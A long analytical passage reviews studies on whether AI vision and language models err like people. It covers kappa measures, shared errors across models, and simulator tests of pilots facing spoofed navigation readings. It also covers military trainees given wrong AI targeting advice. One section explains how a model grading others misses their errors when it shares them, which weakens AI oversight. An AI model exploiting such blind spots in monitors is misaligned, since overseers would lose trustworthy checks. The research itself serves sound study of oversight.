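Part of the gap between people and networks comes from differences in accuracy. On silhouettes, the average person was right 75 percent of the time and the average network 54 percent. That difference alone caps kappa between them at about 0.56, while two equally accurate people could in principle reach 1.

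Kappa is also a noisy measure. Klein and colleagues simulated pairs of observers and found that even with 400 pictures, the 95 percent confidence interval is about 0.2 wide, roughly the size of the difference between people and machines in earlier work. They recommend at least 1,000 pictures per observer and an accuracy near 75 percent, since observers who are almost always right make too few errors to compare.

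They then recalculated the results of a larger study from 2021, in which people and 52 networks classified pictures with 17 kinds of distortion. The main finding held, as people's errors still resembled other people's more than the networks'. The ranking of the networks did not hold, because each network's interval overlapped those of its neighbours. In Brain-Score, a public ranking of networks by their resemblance to the brain, any of the top ten on this measure could have ranked second. Showing that one vision model errs more like people than another therefore takes much more data than most studies have collected.

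### Better models that still err differently

Early networks were worse than people at recognising distorted pictures, and it was possible that their errors would become more human as they improved. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) tested this in *LAION-C* on 58 models, including some older ones for comparison. Many of the newer models had learned from huge collections of web images, which already contain blurred and noisy pictures, so the researchers invented six distortions that the models were unlikely to have seen before. For example, they rebuilt photographs from tiles cut out of other photographs, or covered them with up to 1,200 small stickers. Nineteen people each saw a share of the same pictures, for 2.5 seconds per picture.

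The average person was right 47 percent of the time and the best person 55 percent, while the best model reached 67.5 percent. People were still slightly more accurate on two of the six distortions. But the models still did not err like people. Li and colleagues give the range of kappa between models and people as 0.15 to 0.45 in one place and 0 to 0.4 in another, and say it is about the same as for older models. No two participants saw the same pictures, so the study has no kappa between people for comparison.

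The models probably succeeded by using information that people ignore. Even when the stickers hid about 92 percent of the object, the highest level, some models could still name it, apparently from what little background was visible. A model that relies on the background may also misidentify an object in an unusual place, and a person looking at the object would have a good chance of noticing the error.

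But on pictures this hard, people can't contribute much even if their errors differ from the model's. Suppose a person and a model each get half the pictures right. With a kappa of 0.15, the person would be right on just over 40 percent of the pictures the model got wrong, and with a kappa of 0.45, on under 30 percent. If each got only 10 percent of the pictures wrong, those figures would rise to about three quarters and half. A drone operator looking at a grainy infrared image is probably closer to the case where each gets half the pictures right.

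### Mistakes that people and machines both find tempting

When the machine and the operator are both wrong, it is worse for the operator if they give the same wrong answer. In *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) used the distorted pictures from the 2021 study to calculate both kappa and *misclassification agreement*, which is how often two observers who are both wrong choose the same wrong category. They also sorted the 65 combinations of distortion and strength by how much each lowered human accuracy, so they could compare pictures that were about equally hard for people.

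Almost no model's kappa with a person was as high as the kappa between two people, at any level of difficulty. One person's misclassification of a picture predicted another person's response better than it predicted almost any model's.

On mildly distorted pictures, people often chose the same wrong category, and several models agreed with people almost as often as people agreed with each other. Xu and colleagues attribute this to "false leads", details that point to one wrong answer. With stronger distortion, false leads became rarer and people's errors differed more from person to person. At very low contrast, for instance, people still tended to fail on the same pictures but rarely gave the same wrong answer.

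This suggests that an operator who takes a second look is most likely to confirm the machine's exact mistake when the picture is slightly degraded. A hazy picture in which a truck's load resembles a rack of rockets could mislead both. If the truck were barely visible, the operator might also be wrong, but would be less likely to arrive at "launcher" independently. This is an inference from studies of everyday objects, none of which tested views of vehicles from above.

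Vision-language models, which learn from pictures paired with text, made errors most like people's across the range of difficulty. If operators' systems adopt these models, people may share more errors with them than with older networks, though still fewer than people share with each other.

*Humans Can Decipher Adversarial Images* (Zhou and Firestone, 2019) provides evidence that people and machines are less different than low kappas imply. The study used pictures that other researchers had designed to fool image classifiers, including patterns that look like abstract art or television static. When asked to guess which label a machine had given each picture, people often chose correctly.

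The two findings are compatible because the tasks differ. In a test of error consistency, people say what a picture shows, whereas in Zhou and Firestone's experiments they said how a machine would label it. Someone can see why a machine might call a yellow and black pattern a school bus without believing it is one.

Being able to predict such errors could help or harm an operator. An operator who knows that long shapes on a truck bed tend to fool the software has a reason to check those cases. But one who sees the label first and then notices the long shapes may take them as confirmation. Both responses rely on the same resemblance, and the experiments tested only whether people could see it.

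### A person as the second observer

If people and machines err on different pictures, combining a person's answers with a machine's should remove more errors than combining two machines' answers. Liu, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Human and AI Perceptual Differences in Image Classification Errors*, tested this with 10,000 photographs in ten categories, including trucks, ships and airplanes. Their thirteen classifiers had learned from ordinary annotators' labels, including the mistaken ones, so they could easily have picked up human patterns of error. But the classifiers' errors were much more like each other's than like people's. The classifiers were also more accurate than the annotators, at 84.5 to 90 percent compared with about 82 percent.

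The machines still erred alike after Liu and colleagues retrained them on labels from three different sets of annotators to test whether shared training labels explained the similarity. The researchers scored how well two observers' right and wrong answers matched on a balanced sample, where 0.5 is the chance level. Pairs of machines scored at least 0.59, and machines paired with people scored 0.46 to 0.49. Training the classifiers with different network designs led to the same conclusion.

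In one of their comparisons, the simplest classifier was right on 85 percent of the pictures. A person was right on 72 percent of the pictures it got wrong, while a second classifier was right on only 49 percent of them, even though the second classifier was more accurate overall (90 percent against the person's 82). These figures correspond to a kappa of about 0.10 between the simplest classifier and the person, and 0.56 between the two classifiers.

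Always choosing the right answer when either partner had it would raise the first classifier's accuracy to 95.8 percent when paired with a person, or 92.3 percent when paired with the second classifier. No one can choose that reliably in practice, so Liu and colleagues also tested a simple rule that replaces a classifier's label with its partner's whenever the classifier's confidence falls below a threshold. Under this rule, one person added 5.1 percentage points, the best machine partner added 2.4, and a majority vote of three people added 8.2.

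The rule captures less than half of what the ideal referee gains from one person, partly because it can't correct mistakes the machine makes with high confidence. It would send a person a flickering label with a confidence of 0.5, but never the truck labelled "launcher" at 0.96. People's accuracy in the study depended little on the machine's confidence and was slightly higher on pictures where the machine was confident. They might have caught some of its confident errors if the rule had sent them those pictures.

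These gains come from people who had not seen the machine's answer. The study tests how much useful information people have and uses a mechanical rule to determine when to use it. An operator who approves or rejects a label on a screen has to provide that information and, at the same time, decide when to use it.

### What current vision-language models get wrong

Newer models have surpassed most of those above. In *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors*, Murlidaran and Eckstein (2026) evaluated nine models released between 2017 and 2025, up to GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3. The models described 100 ordinary photographs and 100 film stills of complicated social situations. Twenty people also described each picture, and another group voted for the best human description, which became the standard.

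On the film stills, descriptions from the four oldest models were worse than the lowest-ranked human descriptions, while those from the five newer models came close to the highest-ranked. To check whether the newer models did well only because they had been trained on the films, Murlidaran and Eckstein repeated the test with 100 pictures that had never been online and got similar results.

In a breakdown of errors by type, the newer models rarely overlooked an important object, misidentified one, invented one or left out something they had recognised. But these rare errors could be serious. In one film still, a Gemini model mistook a wall lamp for a second gun.

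Murlidaran and Eckstein covered a third of each picture at a time and recorded how much the description changed. The part that most affected the model's description still differed fairly often from the part that most affected people's descriptions. As in the tests with stickers, a model can give the same description as a person but rely on different evidence, and the difference may show only when some of that evidence is misleading.

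The study provides stronger evidence that errors have become rarer than that the remaining errors differ from human ones. It doesn't measure whether people and models fail on the same pictures, and its accuracy scores come from software that compares the meanings of sentences. Overlap between human and model errors will also become harder to measure as models improve, because there will be fewer errors to compare. A model that errs on one picture in a hundred makes only ten errors on the 1,000 pictures that Klein and colleagues recommend as a minimum.

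### Hazards outside the assigned task

In the tests so far, the task is to say what a picture shows. An operator's software usually has a narrower task, such as finding launchers, and may leave out something important because nobody asked about it. Shin (2026), in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, compares this with an experiment in which people counting basketball passes failed to notice someone in a gorilla suit. Experts made the same kind of error in a later study, in which 83 percent of radiologists searching chest scans for lung nodules did not report a gorilla that the researchers had pasted into the image.

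Shin wrote 64 radiology cases as text, each describing a nodule and a second, life-threatening finding, such as a collapsed lung putting pressure on the heart. When asked to list everything significant, four models reported the second finding almost every time. When asked to work up the nodule in detail, GPT-4o reported the second finding in 8 percent of cases and Claude Haiku 4.5, the best of the four, in 53 percent. GPT-4o still completed the nodule work-up in 88 percent of cases, but left out the dangerous finding in most of those.

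A stricter instruction to report only the nodule reduced the rate to zero in every model, but this mostly shows that the models followed the instruction. Shin replies that people also miss the gorilla because of an instruction, but the comparison is imperfect because nobody forbids them to mention a gorilla. The request for a detailed work-up is more informative because it leaves the model free to add a warning.

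In a second test, Shin pasted a yellow star or a faint disc onto twelve chest images and asked four models either to count the ribs or to describe everything they saw. GPT-4o never mentioned the star while counting, although it nearly always did when describing the picture. Two Claude models mentioned it in about half of the counting trials. The image set was small and included two duplicates and two images that were not X-rays, but leaving these out did not change the direction of the results.

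Shin tested three more capable models on text only. GPT-5 left out the second finding in every usable answer to the narrow instructions, and Gemini 2.5 Pro left it out at least 91 percent of the time. Claude Opus 4.8 reported it in 83 to 96 percent of cases, so the problem is avoidable.

The display doesn't warn an operator when the software omits an object. If the software marks a launcher at a junction but not the ambulance parked beside it, the operator may also miss the ambulance, because both have the task of finding launchers. Kappa can't measure the effect of this shared task in tests where each picture has only one object to name.

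In Shin's test, a second model with a broader instruction reviewed 24 narrow reports for anything critical that was missing. It restored every omitted finding, but it also raised false alerts on 3 of 24 cases that had nothing to find.

### Errors that language models repeat and share

The best evidence on whether machines repeat their own errors and each other's comes from language models that answer written questions. This evidence applies directly to an AI assistant that answers an operator's questions in words, but only by analogy to software that labels drone video. However, the image tests above separately show that vision networks tend to fail on the same images.

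Self-consistent errors are wrong answers that a model repeats each time it is asked the same question. They are hard to find with automatic checks. Tan and colleagues tested four kinds of detector. The table gives the detectors' scores for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on science questions. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| What the detector uses | Errors that vary | Self-consistent errors |
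|---|---|---|
| The probability the model gave to its own words | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| The model's own rating of whether its answer is true | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| How much repeated answers differ in meaning | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| The model's internal activity, read by a trained classifier | 0.92 | 0.79 |

All four did worse on the self-consistent errors, and the same happened with three other models and with a set of trivia questions. The classifier's score fell further, to 0.73, when Tan and colleagues trained it on the trivia questions and tested it on the science questions. Deployed systems often face that situation, because nobody can train a detector on every subject in advance.

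Other errors become rarer as models get larger, but self-consistent errors do not, so they make up a growing share of all errors. If perception models behave the same way, operators of better systems would see fewer errors overall, but a larger share of those errors would come with no warning. Nobody has yet shown this pattern for labels in video.

Different models also share errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models that both got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong answer. Across 71 models and about 14,000 questions from one public leaderboard, the average was 60 percent, compared with the 33 percent expected from random choice among the three wrong options. Across 349 models and about 12,000 questions from another leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, the average was 42 percent, compared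 with 13 percent expected from random choice.

The chance figures assume that all wrong options are equally tempting, which is rarely true of a well-written exam question. Some of the agreement therefore comes from the questions, much as false leads in the pictures led to agreement there. But models from the same company or with the same basic design agreed more often than others, a difference that can't be due to the questions. More accurate models also shared more of their errors, even when they had different makers and designs.

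*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Struber and colleagues, 2025) also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, using a different measure. As Kim and colleagues describe it, the measure adjusts for accuracy like kappa, but it counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and takes into account the probability each model assigned to every option. The image tests don't establish such a trend for vision, and they include very few of the newest models.

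Shared errors make one model an unreliable judge of another. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models, the grading model marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake. It therefore overrated models less accurate than itself, and often overrated those from the same company the most.

Shared errors make voting among models less useful. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. At least one of the 15 had the right answer on 98.4 percent of the questions, but counting votes could not reliably identify that answer.

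Tan and colleagues had earlier found less overlap, with a Llama model repeating only 9.6 percent of a Qwen model's self-consistent errors. The results differ mainly because the teams counted different things. Kim and colleagues looked only at questions that both models got wrong, while Tan and colleagues started from one model's errors, many of which the other model may have avoided. If the second model got just 16 of 100 such questions wrong, and gave the same wrong answer as the first on 60 percent of those 16, it would repeat 9.6 percent of the first model's errors. Tan and colleagues also used open questions, which allow many more wrong answers than multiple-choice questions do.

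A second model can therefore still provide useful evidence, particularly if it does more than cast a vote. Tan and colleagues built a *cross-model probe*, in which a second model reads the question and the first model's answer. One classifier then estimates from the first model's internal activity how likely the answer is to be wrong, and another does the same from the second model's activity. The final score is a weighted average,

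score = (1 − λ) × (first model's score) + λ × (second model's score),

with the weight λ set to whatever works best on a separate batch of questions.

For the Llama model in the table, the probe raised the score on self-consistent errors from 0.79 to 0.87. For a smaller Qwen model, the score rose from 0.83 to 0.85 when a Llama model less than half its size helped, and to 0.88 when a much larger one did. The larger Llama model also helped slightly more than a Qwen model of about the same size, which fits the finding that related models share more errors. Even with the probe, self-consistent errors remained harder to detect than errors that vary, for which the first Llama model's score rose to 0.94.

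## Simulator experiments with false navigation readings

Unlike the people in the picture tests, pilots in a flight simulator have to act on a machine's output, and researchers can falsify their instruments without telling them. The false reading appears on the instrument panel next to others that are still true, rather than as a separate recommendation to accept or reject, as it would from an AI adviser.

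A false position from a satellite navigation receiver can be as internally consistent as the steady "launcher" label.

### Why a false position may raise no alarm

Jamming drowns out satellite signals with noise, so the receiver can't compute a position and the fault is obvious. Spoofing makes the receiver report a wrong position that "looks legitimate" (RNT Foundation, *GNSS Interference in Maritime*, 2026).

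Real GPS signals are weak, and a stronger false signal easily overpowers them. Durieux, Taylor and colleagues (2025) explain in *GPS Spoofing Attacks and Pilot Responses Using a Flight Simulator Environment* that the most advanced spoofers synchronise their signals perfectly with those of the satellites. The ranges the receiver measures are then consistent with each other and pass the residual test, but they give a false position. If no other system on board gives a conflicting reading, no alarm goes off, and the pilot has to notice the fault from smaller clues, such as reaching a waypoint later than the display predicted.

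Older equipment is easier to spoof. Todd Humphreys, quoted in UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *Hundreds of Ships in Middle East Struggle Against GNSS Interference* (2026), said that many ships use only the original civilian GPS signal, which is simple to spoof. He said that the built-in GPS receivers in all aircraft flying today also use only that signal.

Much real spoofing is cruder and easier to notice than most of the attacks simulated in the experiments. A pilot named Hay, who moderated a panel on spoofing at an international pilots' conference, told the local news site KEYT that the map and the time stop matching. Admiralty (2025), the UK's publisher of nautical charts, gives examples of ships appearing to circle an offshore platform or to be at an airport. None of the experiments falsified everything the pilot could see.

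### Student pilots with a false display

Durieux and colleagues tested 30 student pilots in a moving simulator set up as a Cessna 172, a small propeller aircraft. One of the two main cockpit screens showed speed, heading and guidance to the next waypoint, and the other showed a moving map. Each student flew three flights, and the researchers' software changed some of the readings partway through.

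| Flight | What was false | What could expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Naples to Fort Myers, about 15 minutes | Distance, time and course to the next waypoint, which led towards the wrong airport | The moving map, which showed the aircraft's real path |
| Approach to Tampa, about 10 minutes, in poor visibility | Speed, shown as too high, and a heading that led to the wrong one of two parallel runways | Steady engine power and a separate airspeed indicator |
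| Daytona Beach to Ormond Beach, about 5 minutes | Speed, which fell to 60 knots and then to zero | Normal engine readings and the view outside |

Some of the false readings were more plausible than others. A slightly wrong course could pass for a correct one, but a flying aircraft can't have an airspeed of zero. The last flight therefore tested whether students could work out what was wrong more than whether they noticed a problem.

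Beginners took 52.3 seconds on average to respond, students with a private licence 46.9 seconds, and those with a commercial licence or instructor rating 42.0 seconds. Durieux and colleagues report a very large statistical effect of experience on these times (*F* = 221.9), but the test appears to be faulty. You get the same value if you number the experience levels 1, 2 and 3 and compare those numbers with the three average times, as if they were two groups of measurements. That would only show that the average times are larger than the level numbers. The paper doesn't report how much the times varied within each level, so the ten-second difference could be due to chance.

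In a separate test, experience was also associated with better outcomes (*p* = 0.005). The researchers classed each flight as a success, a failure or a danger. A flight was a failure if, for example, the student followed the false course, or decided the airspeed indicator had broken and began the wrong procedure while ignoring correct readings elsewhere. It was a danger if the student lost control of the situation, for instance by diving steeply to regain speed the aircraft had never lost. More experienced students were also more likely to radio for help when unsure.

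Students at every level seem to have assumed at first that a radio or navigation instrument had failed. This was a sensible guess, because the false speed on the second and third flights was indicated airspeed, which aircraft normally measure from air pressure, not from satellites. Real GPS spoofing would not usually change it, so those two flights resembled an instrument failure at least as much as an attack. Students also didn't have to identify spoofing to succeed, since they could rely on the readings that were still true.

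Many students spent little time looking at those readings. They spent 70.7 percent of their viewing time on the group of displays that included the false ones, and they hardly looked at the map during the second and third flights. Durieux and colleagues suggest that experienced students spread their attention more evenly, which may have helped them find the conflict sooner.

When students did look elsewhere, they often seemed to be seeking support for their first explanation. The researchers call this confirmation bias and saw it about equally often at all three levels (*p* = 0.92). Fixation on the GPS, overconfidence in it and sticking to a first assumption were all less common among experienced students. If these observations are right, experience helps pilots look at more instruments but doesn't stop them from interpreting what they see to fit what they already believe.

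The evidence for this is weak. One analyst decided whether each student showed each bias, without a validated measure or a second person to check the coding. The study had only seven beginners and nine advanced students, so it could easily have missed a real difference in confirmation bias. Durieux and colleagues treat these observations as a source of hypotheses.

The simulator did not allow the researchers to falsify the moving map, so the next screen always showed the aircraft's true position, which probably made the false course easier to catch. In other ways, detection was harder than in a real flight, because the researchers removed the backup systems and alarms, and there was no air traffic controller to notice an aircraft going the wrong way. Some students also flew more recklessly than they would have in a real aircraft.

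### One beacon that contradicts the others

In *Are pilots prepared for a cyber-attack?* (2018), Gontar, Homans and colleagues falsified the reading from a single radio beacon on the approach to Munich. A cockpit needle points towards the beacon and normally swings round when the aircraft passes over it, but the researchers made it swing 8 nautical miles before the beacon. The pilots were supposed to turn left 3.8 miles before the beacon, so any who trusted the needle would think they had missed the turn and would turn at once, about four miles too soon.

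This false reading contradicted the remaining beacons, which were correct, and the ground, which pilots could see by flying below the cloud. The researchers wanted a problem that about half of the pilots would fail to solve. They recruited 22 pilots and analysed the flights of 21, who ranged from trainees with 140 flight hours to a veteran with 23,000. The pilots thought the study was about cockpit design.

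Each pilot flew the approach once without a warning and once after the controller said the aircraft might be under cyber-attack. The false needle swing happened on both flights for ten pilots and on neither flight for the other eleven.

| | Wrong turns without a warning | Wrong turns with a warning |
|---|---|---|
| False beacon | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Normal beacon | 0 of 11 | 3 of 11 |

The false beacon clearly misled pilots. Inexperience is unlikely to explain their wrong turns, because the group that received the false beacon averaged about 6,100 flight hours, compared with 950 for the other group.

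The warning seems to have helped when it was true and done harm when it was false. Pilots made 6 wrong turns in the 21 flights with a warning and 6 in the 21 without one. The groups are too small to show that the warning had any effect, but the pattern fits the earlier point that operators can catch more errors without getting better at telling false readings from true ones. Attacks are much rarer in practice than in this experiment, so a warning that was often false would probably cause more wrong turns than it prevented.

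Eye-tracking suggests that the pilots with the false beacon were looking in roughly the right place, yet most of them still turned too early. In the 25 seconds after the needle swung, with no warning, they spent 47 percent of their viewing time on the navigation instruments and 35 percent on basic flight instruments such as speed and altitude, compared with 27 and 60 percent for the other group. The pilots who turned early probably failed either to recognise the conflict or to act on it. They were also flying by hand and had little time to think, because a pilot who has overshot a turn needs to turn immediately.

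### A false landing path that fits the cockpit instruments

*A View from the Cockpit* (Smith, Strohmeier and colleagues, 2020) tested 30 pilots qualified to fly the Airbus A320. One attack falsified the *glideslope*, a radio beam that leads an aircraft down to the runway at an angle of about 3 degrees. The false beam had the same angle but ended 2.05 kilometres further along the runway. A pilot who followed it would see a centred needle and a normal rate of descent, both consistent with a correct approach, but would be 107 metres too high the whole way and might not have enough runway left to stop.

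No alarm went off. The approach chart lists the correct height at given distances, so pilots could have caught the problem early by carefully comparing their height with the chart. But many said everything seemed fine at first. The error became more obvious when they could see the lights beside the runway, which show two red and two white to a pilot on the correct path and four white to one who is too high.

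All 30 pilots noticed that something was wrong. Four corrected their path by eye and landed. The other 26 left the cloud at about 1,000 feet and broke off the approach soon after, at an average height of 930 feet, a little over a minute before they would have touched down. Eleven of them then avoided the whole landing system because they couldn't tell which part was faulty, while eight worked out that only the vertical guidance was wrong and kept using the rest.

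Smith and colleagues also gave the pilots two kinds of false alarm. In one attack, a terrain alarm sounded about 500 feet above the ground on a normal approach. Twenty pilots abandoned the approach, most of them before descending another 100 feet, which took roughly nine seconds. The other ten landed, seven of them because they had recognised the alarm as false. In the other attack, the collision-avoidance system repeatedly reported aircraft that didn't exist and gave instructions to climb or descend. Most pilots realised these aircraft weren't real, because they moved strangely, the controller couldn't see them and such instructions normally come once a year at most. Yet 29 of the 30 pilots followed the instructions while the system was in its normal mode. On average, they received between four and five instructions before turning down the system's sensitivity.

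Pilots reacted quickly to the false alarms because of their training, not because they had found the fault. They must obey a collision order even if they doubt it. Nothing prompted them to react to the false glideslope, and they reached the right conclusion only when better evidence appeared.

These differences cannot be attributed to consistency alone, because the three attacks involved different systems with different procedures, and every pilot faced them in the same order. The pilots also knew that the study was about cyber-attacks, though not which systems would be affected or when. Smith and colleagues expect that this made them more alert than usual, so they probably performed better than they would have in normal flight.

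*Investigation of the Impact of an Undetected Instrument Landing System Failure* (2025) tested six pilots who didn't know that anything would fail. One was an airline captain with about 7,000 hours in aeroplanes, and the others had between 94 and 167. After three normal approaches, they flew one in cloud in which the landing needles stayed centred and no failure flag appeared while the aircraft drifted off course. Five of the six broke off the approach, most of them after leaving the cloud and seeing the runway or its lights. The remaining pilot saw the runway, corrected the path and landed safely.

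One of the five pilots became suspicious almost immediately. The paper doesn't report exactly what the pilot noticed, but the needles may have been too steady. Small errors in manual flight keep the needles moving, so a perfectly centred needle is a little odd. An output can be so consistent that it looks wrong to someone who knows how the instrument normally behaves. Pilots in the A320 study would not have had this clue, because the needle showing the false glideslope still responded to the aircraft's movements.

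### Noticing the true source

The results from Munich seem to contradict the hypothesis that consistent errors are harder to catch. The false needle swing misled six of ten pilots even though it disagreed with other cockpit instruments. The false glideslope agreed with the main landing instruments, but none of the 30 A320 pilots followed it all the way to landing.

A likely explanation is that the Munich pilots had to choose which other instruments to consult and work out which one was wrong, while the aircraft appeared to be flying past its turn. The A320 pilots saw the runway lights without having to search for them, because pilots look for the runway when they leave the cloud. The lights also have one clear meaning. But the A320 pilots had other advantages, including knowing that an attack might come, so this comparison can't confirm the explanation.

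The first flight in the study by Durieux and colleagues fits the same explanation. The students had a correct map in front of them throughout, but it helped only those who compared it with the guidance. A correct source on the display helps little if the operator has no particular reason to look at it.

Smith and colleagues mention an earlier simulator study of six kinds of attack on navigation and flight management systems. Crews noticed most of the attacks but missed some.

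### What navigators at sea report

Real crews may have fewer sources of true readings than the pilots in these experiments. In 2026 the UK's Royal Institute of Navigation published a survey of ship's officers and others who work with ships. Shipping Telegraph's *Mapping GNSS interference on shipping from the Black Sea to the Gulf* gives the details. (GNSS means satellite navigation systems in general.) Of 271 respondents, 212 had experienced interference. More than half were captains, and 61 percent worked on tankers.

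Twenty percent of survey respondents were not confident that they could easily detect jamming of their systems, and 27 percent were not confident that they could easily detect spoofing. The figure was 36 percent for spoofing of AIS, the system ships use to broadcast their positions to each other. This order makes sense because a jammed receiver shows no position, while a spoofed one shows a false position. But the survey has a margin of error of 6 percentage points, so the difference between jamming and ordinary spoofing may be small.

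The survey answers measure navigators' confidence, not their ability to detect false readings. A navigator who followed a false position without noticing would not report it, so the survey misses the cases that matter most here. Some respondents may also be confident because the only attacks they have caught were obvious.

The survey is better evidence of what happens when a navigator tries to check a position. Interference affected the satellite receiver for 85 percent of respondents, the electronic chart for 70 percent and the radar for 51 percent. Some also reported problems with the gyrocompass, the speed log and the ship's clock. Many of these devices don't need satellite signals for their main job, but manufacturers have connected them to the receiver. RNT Foundation reports that Captain Ivana-Maria Carionni-Burnett, who chairs the Institute's maritime group, warned that traditional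 navigation can't overcome the problem when receivers are built into a ship's critical systems.

A navigator who compares the chart with the radar overlay may be comparing two displays that rely on the same false position. Taking a bearing on a lighthouse by eye would be an independent check, but it takes more effort, and there may be no lighthouse in sight.

Crews today are probably more aware of GPS spoofing than the pilots tested in 2018 were. In a 2024 survey of almost 2,000 flight crew by the GPS Spoofing Workgroup, an aviation industry group, about 70 percent rated their concern about spoofing's effect on safety as very high or extreme. Awareness may make crews check their instruments more often, but instruments that depend on GPS still can't provide an independent check.

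### When no true source remains

In every experiment described here, the pilot could still consult at least one correct source. The studies can therefore show how pilots find a conflict and how long they take, but not what pilots would do if every source agreed with the false reading.

If every instrument shows the same false position and the pilot can't see outside or ask anyone, even the most skilled pilot can't find the error by checking the instruments, and no experiment is needed to show this. The pilot's own expectations, such as a sense that the coast should have appeared by now, may be the only independent check left. A spoofer can weaken that check by moving the false position away from the true one slowly enough.

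The cases in between matter more in practice, but none of these studies tested them systematically. Detecting a false glideslope, for example, can depend heavily on a single source, the view of the runway lights. At a normal descent rate of about 700 feet per minute, a pilot who leaves the cloud at 1,000 feet has about 86 seconds to see the lights and react, while one who leaves it at 300 feet has about 26. The A320 pilots said that the attack would be much harder to detect in poor visibility. Some thought that a false path ending short of the runway would be more dangerous than one ending too far along it, because the approach might look normal until very late.

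A better experiment would give all pilots the same false position and remove the true sources one at a time, first the map, then the view outside, then the controller, to measure how much each helps pilots detect the error. It would also compare a false position that moves smoothly with one that jumps, keeping the same true sources available, to test whether consistency itself makes pilots less likely to check them.

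## Experiments on target identification with AI advice

A pilot has to notice one false reading among many true ones, whereas an operator of targeting software usually has to accept or reject an identification, such as "launcher". Several research teams have tested how people respond when the identification is wrong, mostly with military trainees or serving personnel. In some experiments, people adopted the machine's mistakes. In others, they ignored the machine or trusted it less than they trusted a human analyst.

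### Identifying aircraft before and after advice

Horowitz and Kahn (2023; journal version 2024) devised an aircraft identification test for a survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries. In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with the 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

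Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the taper of their wings and the shapes of their wing tips and tails. After five practice rounds, they had ten test rounds with a time limit of 7 or 10 seconds and some features partly or fully covered. In each round, they gave an answer, usually saw a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst, and then kept or changed their answer. About one round in nine had no recommendation. The advice was right half the time, at random. Participants read that the adviser had either been extensively tested or was still being tested.

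Kahn and colleagues looked for automation bias in the five easier rounds, where participants could see enough to work out the right answer. They counted each time a participant changed an answer to match wrong AI advice. Cadets did this in 3.9 percent of their rounds (20 of 516) and civilians in 9.0 percent of theirs (143 of 1,592).

These percentages understate how often people followed wrong advice, because the totals include the rounds in which the AI was right. Kahn and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to the 870 rounds with wrong advice and complete data, adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI. The model predicts that cadets would follow wrong advice 8.3 percent of the time and civilians 18.2 percent, about double the earlier percentages, as expected if half of the advice was wrong.

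These rates include people whose first answer was already wrong and matched the AI's advice, so the advice could not have misled them. The rate must be higher among people who started with the right answer.

Kahn and colleagues also report that people rejected correct advice in 44.4 percent of the cadets' rounds and 45.1 percent of the civilians', much more often than they followed wrong advice. They call this algorithm aversion, but the numbers probably don't measure it. The count covers everyone who did not change their answer, so it probably includes many people who had agreed with the advice from the start. If the AI was right in half of the cadets' 516 rounds, the cadets would have rejected correct advice in 229 of about 258 rounds, or 89 percent, which is hard to believe of people who got 77 percent of the practice rounds right.

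The paper says that the analysis kept only the rounds in which the advice contradicted the first answer, but the totals suggest otherwise. Four of the nine conditions involved AI advice, so 236 cadets playing five rounds each should have produced about 524 rounds with AI advice, close to the 516 in the results. Advice that is right half the time contradicts about half of first answers, however skilled the person is, so keeping only the contradictions would have left about 260 rounds. The experiment provides useful evidence about wrong advice, but little about how often people reject correct advice.

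The cadets resisted wrong advice better than the civilians did, and Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and familiarity with AI may explain this. The cadets knew more about AI and were less likely to think it was more accurate than people. But the civilians had taken the test three years earlier, when people had less experience with AI tools, and the cadets were not randomly assigned to attend West Point.

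The civilians may also have been worse at the task. They got 52 percent of the practice rounds right, when guessing between the two answers would give 50 percent, even though those rounds had no time limit and all the features were visible. Someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice, so some of what looks like automation bias may have been sensible. The difference between the groups remained after the adjustment for practice scores, but a score from five rounds is a rough measure of skill.

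Cadets changed their answers in 8.5 percent of rounds when the adviser had gone through extensive testing and in 4.6 percent when it was still in testing. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made little difference. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. A good test record usually does mean that a system is more reliable, but in this experiment the well-tested adviser was wrong just as often as the other one. The cadets had no way of knowing this, and an operator would be in a similar position when well-tested software processes a scene it was never tested on.

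### Random advice and ignored labels

Earlier experiments found a larger effect, even though people again gave their own answer first. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, had participants in simulated drone strikes identify enemies and civilian allies. A robot then gave a random opinion, and participants could reverse their decision. Their accuracy fell by about 20 percent in both experiments.

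People whose first answer was wrong were less confident and reversed it more often, so random disagreement corrected some mistakes, but it caused more than it corrected. Participants were also less willing to change an answer from ally to enemy than from enemy to ally. Holbrook and colleagues suggest that people may resist bad advice to harm someone more than bad advice to hold back. If so, an operator who has identified a vehicle correctly might be more likely to accept a false "truck" label for a launcher than a false "launcher" label for a truck.

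An Australian Army study, *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, found no such effect. Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues tested 81 trainee officers in 2024. Each trainee played a gunner who controlled a weapon remotely to protect a reconnaissance party 500 metres away. The trainees watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds in which a stranger appeared, carrying a weapon in some clips and a camera or phone in others. Their orders allowed them to shoot only if they positively identified hostile intent.

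Some clips had boxes and labels that imitated the output of object-recognition software, and the labels were right in some clips and wrong in others. Neither right nor wrong labels had a statistically significant effect on whether trainees made the correct decision. The object the stranger carried had a much larger effect. In the sharper version of the first set of clips, the rate of correct decisions estimated from the fitted model was about 93 percent when the stranger had a rifle, but only about 29 percent when the stranger had a camera.

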